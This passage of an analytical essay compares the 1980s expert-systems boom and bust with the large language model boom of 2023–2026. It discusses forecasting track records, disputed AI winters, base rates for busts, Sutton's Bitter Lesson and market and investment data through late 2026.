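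By the end of 2024 the answer was a clear no. AI use had exploded after November 2022, according to EconoFact. Haigh, quoted in the forum post *Criticism of AI hypes*, notes that in June 2024 Nvidia, which makes the processors that run most AI models, became the most valuable company in the world. McCluskey had therefore put 40% on what happened. The Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. His score is 0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1² = 0.62. Someone who knew nothing and gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third would have scored 0.67.

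That is a small margin, mostly because he gave so much probability to the ambiguous outcome. He did better on the question that divided him from Hanson, since he thought a clear absence of decline was four times as likely as a clear decline. He was also willing to bet that AI researchers would spend more on computing in 2024 than in 2019, and they spent far more.

McCluskey's reasons are more useful than his score. He examined the industry part by part and concluded that companies were adopting AI cluelessly, as Hanson said, but that he could infer little from this about the leading laboratories. He expected shorter cycles than in the past because research had moved from universities to companies, which find out sooner whether something works. He also admitted that Microsoft's recent $1 billion investment in OpenAI was "well outside of patterns that I'm familiar with" and left him confused.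 OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT, so the fact that least fitted the historical pattern was among the most important. He was still a cautious investor, and had bought Nvidia shares in 2017 and 2018 only until their price, relative to earnings, scared him away. The shares rose 16-fold between October 2022 and October 2025, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (2025).

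### What people were forecasting in the 1980s

Hanson used past booms to judge both whether investment would collapse and when human-level AI would arrive. The expert systems bust is much more relevant to the first question than to the second. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) made the most careful case for separating the two questions in a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how far to discount current AI forecasts because of past hype. He read or skimmed several histories of the field, traced many published predictions to their original sources to see them in context, and tried to imagine how he would have reacted to them at the time.

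Muehlhauser concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good, for example, guessed in 1962 that machines would begin designing better machines around 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they remembered that earlier predictions had failed. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks.

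The evidence for this last point is mixed, as Muehlhauser acknowledged. A 1982 article in Fortune opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of genuine machine intelligence, but most of it described how hard even simple programs were to build, and it ended with a warning about exaggeration. Feigenbaum and McCorduck promised much more in their book. Muehlhauser's strongest evidence is a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI, or something like it. Only three were made from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three were based on extrapolating the growth of computing power to the point where machines might match the human brain, and had little to do with expert systems.

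The collection has gaps. Contractors for an organisation with close links to one group of futurists assembled it, and about 70% of the forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, that group, or a single series of interviews. Surveys don't fill these gaps. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human level, and 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later. Muehlhauser knew of no other such survey until 2005, and so of none from the height of the expert systems boom.

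The choice of quotations also affects the record. Mitchell counts Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, among the optimists of 1961 because he expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser cites remarks from the same year in which Shannon doubted that existing kinds of computer would suffice and suggested machines in which no single component has an easily described function. These views are consistent, but a reader who saw only one quotation would misjudge him. Mitchell also quotes Herbert Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years. Muehlhauser points out that Simon went on to describe jobs in which people would keep an advantage. But Haigh quotes another passage by Simon from 1960 that is just as sweeping.

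If Muehlhauser is right, the bust is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI. Checking whether such forecasts tend to be too early requires a set whose dates have passed. Several from the 1960s qualify, and they were badly wrong, but the forecasts from the 1980s were mainly about sales. The market for rule-based programs failed while computing power kept growing, so its failure did not test Moravec's or Waltz's reasoning. The trend behind those three forecasts even contributed to the bust, because cheaper computers helped ruin the Lisp machine makers.

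### How many busts there have been

Estimating a base rate for AI investment requires a list of booms and busts, and historians disagree about which to include. Mitchell, like many writers, counts two AI winters, the first in the 1970s, but Haigh denies that the first one happened. In the usual account, the 1973 Lighthill report destroyed British support for AI and made American funders more sceptical. Haigh writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that Britain's Science Research Council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, and that its effect elsewhere is unclear. Congress separately barred DARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose, which hurt a few leading American laboratories.

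The wider field was growing quickly. The AI special interest group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, after supposedly the worst years of the winter. By then it included one in eleven of the society's members. The society's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Haigh suspects that the story of a winter spread because people at the laboratories that lost money also gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs.

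Haigh's membership figures measure interest rather than funding, so they don't rule out a loss of money. But other histories don't agree on a general slump either, and the only bust they all accept is that of the late 1980s. Muehlhauser found that a standard textbook puts AI's "dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes".

Forecasters can learn little from so few cases, as a simple calculation illustrates. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of an event from a short record. Here, it estimates the chance that a boom ends in a bust as (busts + 1) / (booms + 2). The rule treats all booms as alike and assumes that, before any evidence, every possible rate of failure is equally likely.

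| How one counts the past | Chance that the next boom busts |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 50% |
| One boom, one bust (the 1980s only) | 67% |
| Two booms, two busts (a 1970s winter included) | 75% |
| Two booms, one bust (a 1960s boom, but no winter after it) | 50% |

The last row combines Muehlhauser's view that hype peaked before 1973 with Haigh's view that no winter followed, which returns the estimate to its value before any evidence. The rule also has no term for time, so an estimate of 75% in 2016 would have been equally compatible with a bust in 2017 or 2040.

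## Comparisons with large language models, 2023–2026

Because there are so few past booms to count, some writers have instead compared the expert systems boom with the present one in detail. Senator's 2026 paper makes the most direct comparison. It measures research interest by counting paper titles at the main American AI conference. The number of titles that mentioned large language models rose from 2 in 2023 to 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. At the first of these conferences, in 1980, 8 titles contained the word "expert".

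These counts show how suddenly language models became fashionable, but not what share of research involved them, because the conference has grown enormously and Senator does not give totals. The counts also miss work that goes by other names. Senator counted 23 papers in 1982 that described applications, but only four had "expert" in the title. Titles also don't show whether anyone uses the systems. Senator's count from a companion conference is more useful here because it covers deployed applications. Language models first appeared in those titles in 2025, in four of nine papers.

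The difference in money is even larger. Senator compares about $1 billion in 1985 with more than $252 billion of corporate investment in AI in 2024. The later figure covers all kinds of AI, and prices roughly tripled between the two years, but neither fact comes close to explaining the gap.

Senator proposes that a boom can end in three ways. In disillusionment, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations, funding dries up and researchers avoid its name. In realism, the excitement subsides gradually as people learn what the technology does well and build it into larger systems. In an explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He thinks realism is the most likely outcome for language models, and hopes for it, but gives no probabilities.

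His examples fit more than one ending. He classifies expert systems as ending in disillusionment, but also notes that Oracle and other database companies added rule processing to their products, which fits his definition of realism. He classifies the internet as ending in explosion, though many investors lost their money in the dot-com crash. The same boom can end differently for investors, researchers and users.

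### Reasons to expect another disappointment

Haigh's 2025 column in Communications of the ACM, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, brings his history of AI up to the present. He writes that AI still attracts enormous hype, needs the fastest computers, and is a label for an arbitrary collection of technologies, as it was in the twentieth century. But most of the work has moved from universities to companies, the funding now comes from investors instead of governments, and the large technology companies use the results throughout their products.

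Haigh predicts that investors will be disappointed even if the technology lives up to the hype. Railways transformed the United States, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It has since fallen out of the top 50, although its sales and profits are higher than they were then. Haigh writes that investors in the hottest areas are always disappointed, but a few famous busts are weak evidence for such a general claim.

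In *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, Brooks (2026) thinks today's learning methods may stop being the best solution to new problems, as steam power did around 1900. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. Later improvements allowed them to power factories, trains and ocean-going ships, and from 1884 steam turbines generated electricity. But steam cars lost to petrol ones, and steam did not suit aeroplanes. Because new technologies take decades to become practical, Brooks wants researchers to work on successors to today's learning methods now.

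Brooks says nobody knows when this will happen, and his example of steam suggests it could take a very long time. Someone who sold their shares in steam in 1750 because all technologies are eventually replaced would have been right about that but sold about 150 years too early. Steam also kept its existing uses, whereas many companies stopped using expert systems they had already installed.

### Written rules and learned knowledge

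The main argument against the parallel comes from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which does not mention expert systems. Sutton described a recurring pattern in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps at first, but progress levels off and a more general method eventually overtakes theirs by using far more computing power for search or learning. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argued that this happens because computing power keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it keep improving.

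Expert systems fit this pattern well. A faster computer could run XCON's rules in less time, but people still had to write every rule. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the essay owed at least as much to the earlier era of symbolic AI, which he had lived through, as to events around 2019.

Unlike expert systems, language models learn from text and improve with more computing power. But Sutton does not see them as a clear success for his theory. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 podcast interview with Patel, he said that language models also build in a great deal of human knowledge, since people wrote the text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel objected that laboratories already use reinforcement learning to teach language models to solve hard mathematical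 problems. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate what follows from mathematical assumptions but has to learn how the physical world behaves by observing it.

Sutton has cofounded a company to build such systems, so he has a commercial interest in this forecast. If he is right, one learning method will replace another. That could ruin companies that invested only in language models, but it would not show that learning from data has the same weakness as writing rules.

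Many buyers of expert systems failed to maintain them. Maintenance is harder in one way for language models and easier in another. When Mycin made a mistake, a doctor could trace it and add the missing rule. A language model stores what it has learned in an enormous number of numerical weights, which Senator considers difficult if not impossible for people to examine. Sutton's cofounder, Khurram Javed, explained to Sequoia Capital that updating a whole model on a single new example damages what it already knows. Some developers avoid this by collecting data from many users and updating the model in large batches. Otherwise the weights stay fixed after release. A user can add new facts in a conversation, but the model does not learn them permanently.

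DEC had to maintain its expert systems on its own, whereas a few laboratories retrain large language models for all their customers. A company that uses one of these models shares the cost of retraining with other customers and mainly has to keep its own documents current.

Expert systems and large language models can also both produce wrong answers that look right. Haigh tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a well-known puzzle in which a game show contestant should switch doors to improve the odds of winning a car. He changed a word or two to create six versions in which switching no longer helped. In one, the host opened a door and revealed the car. ChatGPT recommended switching every time, and Haigh concluded that it was imitating familiar solutions instead of reasoning.

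He was testing a much older model than those of late 2026, which have solved problems no human had solved. His explanation no longer fits the best systems. But their most impressive results are in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of a formal proof. Most companies have no such check for a legal letter or a sales forecast, so success in mathematics is weaker evidence that these systems are reliable in ordinary work.

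### Hardware, money and customers

Lisp machines came from small manufacturers, and cheaper general-purpose computers overtook them. Senator points out that AI chips now come from some of the richest companies in the world and work alongside other computing equipment. Ordinary computers therefore seem less likely to replace them suddenly. Parekh (2026), in *‘The World on its Shoulders’ in AI*, reported in August that analysts expected Nvidia's quarterly sales to be $92 billion. But that month Nvidia also took on a different kind of risk when it joined six Wall Street firms in a $500 billion plan to finance AI, in which it guarantees up to a quarter of some transactions. If a customer it has guaranteed can't pay, Nvidia could both lose future sales and owe the lender money.

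The spending is also large compared with the economy. Fortune (2026) gives a projection of $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for AI infrastructure over the next few years, or 2–3% of GDP. OpenAI, Anthropic, five large technology companies and some start-ups account for all of it. In the 1980s, governments and many companies paid for expert systems, and the sums were too small for their loss to do much damage outside the industry.

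Language models have far more users than expert systems had. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to the economist Storm, who nevertheless considers the boom a bubble. Senator cites a finding that 78% of organisations use some form of AI in at least one part of their work. He also suggests that even a successful expert system might have made little difference to productivity because it did only a small part of a job. Diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's job, so a program that did it perfectly would save little time. A single language model can help with many parts of a job, but wide use does not prove that it saves much time in any of them.

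Many users also pay nothing, so investors care more about revenue. *The AI Boom Is Impressive. Can It Last?* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filings show very fast revenue growth and improving economics, but also growing commitments to buy computing power, competition from models that anyone can download, and a dependence on coding. Programming has some of the advantages that made XCON's task suitable for automation, since a programmer can run the code and often find out quickly whether it works. Demand from programmers is therefore real, but it does not guarantee equal demand in fields where mistakes are harder to find.

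### The 95% failure rate

Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. He does not give the number of companies or the definition of failure. A 95% abandonment rate would be a terrible result, but if failure means only that a pilot has not yet measurably increased profit, the figure could include many programs that employees find useful.

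Gill found that most of the commercial expert systems he traced had fallen out of use within about five years. The finding on pilots is not directly comparable, because companies run pilots partly to find out what won't work. The Butler Cox Foundation's 1987 survey is a closer match, because most of the organisations in it were still developing or testing their systems. An equivalent of Gill's survey would list the language model applications in regular use in 2025 and check in 2030 how many were still in use.

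### Three meanings of "bust"

People who predict an AI bust may mean that share prices will fall, research money will dry up, or the technology will stop improving. By early December 2026, share prices had fallen considerably, but research money had not dried up at the leading companies and the technology was plainly still improving.

On 5 November the main index of American chip stocks fell 12.25%, its worst day since March 2020, which left it more than a third below its June peak (Rastogi, 2026, *Dead Load*). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Taiwan's main index fell by a record 3,737.67 points (The Irish Times, 2026, *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?*), though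 records measured in points are easier to set when an index is high. The American chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*).

Investors still backed AI, however. Anthropic went public on 19 November, two weeks after the worst day. It raised $81.3 billion, a record for an initial public offering, and ended the day worth about $1.76 trillion, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). The company had reported a net loss of $104 billion for the previous nine months.

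According to Communications of the ACM, in the winter after the expert systems boom, investors stopped funding AI start-ups, research grants became harder to get, and attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Nothing like that had happened to the leading AI companies by late 2026. Four large technology companies alone planned to spend more than $740 billion that year, mostly on data centres, and some of that capacity supports research. But research now depends much more on investors than it did in the 1980s. If share prices stayed low and companies could not raise money, they might cut research faster than a government agency would.

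The technology was still improving quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used OpenAI's data to study pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The data come only from OpenAI and measure how well its models predict the company's own code. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

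Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of new abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with AI, followed in November.

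Investors can lose money even as a technology improves, because a company can still go bankrupt if it has borrowed more than its customers will ever pay. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial bubbles, told Tech Brew (2025) that shareholders suffered badly when Britain's railway mania collapsed in the nineteenth century, but that railway traffic kept growing.

### A base rate from 200 booms

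William Gildea has tried to calculate how often investors lose in this way. He studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required a physical buildout, such as British bicycle making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and in those busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*).

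This is a far larger sample than the two or three booms in AI's own history. If the 200 cases were independent and representative, the margin of error would be only about six percentage points. The choice of cases matters more, and Warren and Gildea's article does not explain how Gildea selected the technologies or how large a fall he counted as a bust. Failed booms may be easier to find in historical records because they ruined people, which would make the rate too high. Simultaneous booms may also have failed for a shared reason, such as a banking crisis, so the 200 cases may provide much less information than 200 independent ones would.

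The expert systems boom would probably not qualify for the sample, because it required so little construction. Gildea's base rate concerns whether investors in data centres will lose money, not whether companies will stop using language models or whether progress in AI will slow.

According to Warren and Gildea, AI shares two traits with the earlier busts: investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and outside money, much of it borrowed, is paying for construction. Unlike companies in the earlier busts, though, AI companies have so far not built ahead of demand from paying customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service.

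A year earlier, the evidence had looked worse. Fortune (2025) described a dashboard of bubble indicators by Azeem Azhar, who founded the newsletter in which Warren and Gildea published their estimate. The only indicator in the danger zone compared AI revenue with investment. The two measures can differ without either being wrong, because investment includes unfinished data centres, while the 143% figure covers only those already running.

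Revenue will have to grow quickly to cover the rest. Warren and Gildea calculate that paying for the data centres committed for the next two years would require revenue to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold over that period, though companies could still cancel some chip orders. The revenue estimate may also include what AI laboratories pay to rent computing power. If so, some of that revenue is money the laboratories raised from investors, and it could shrink quickly if investors stopped supplying more.
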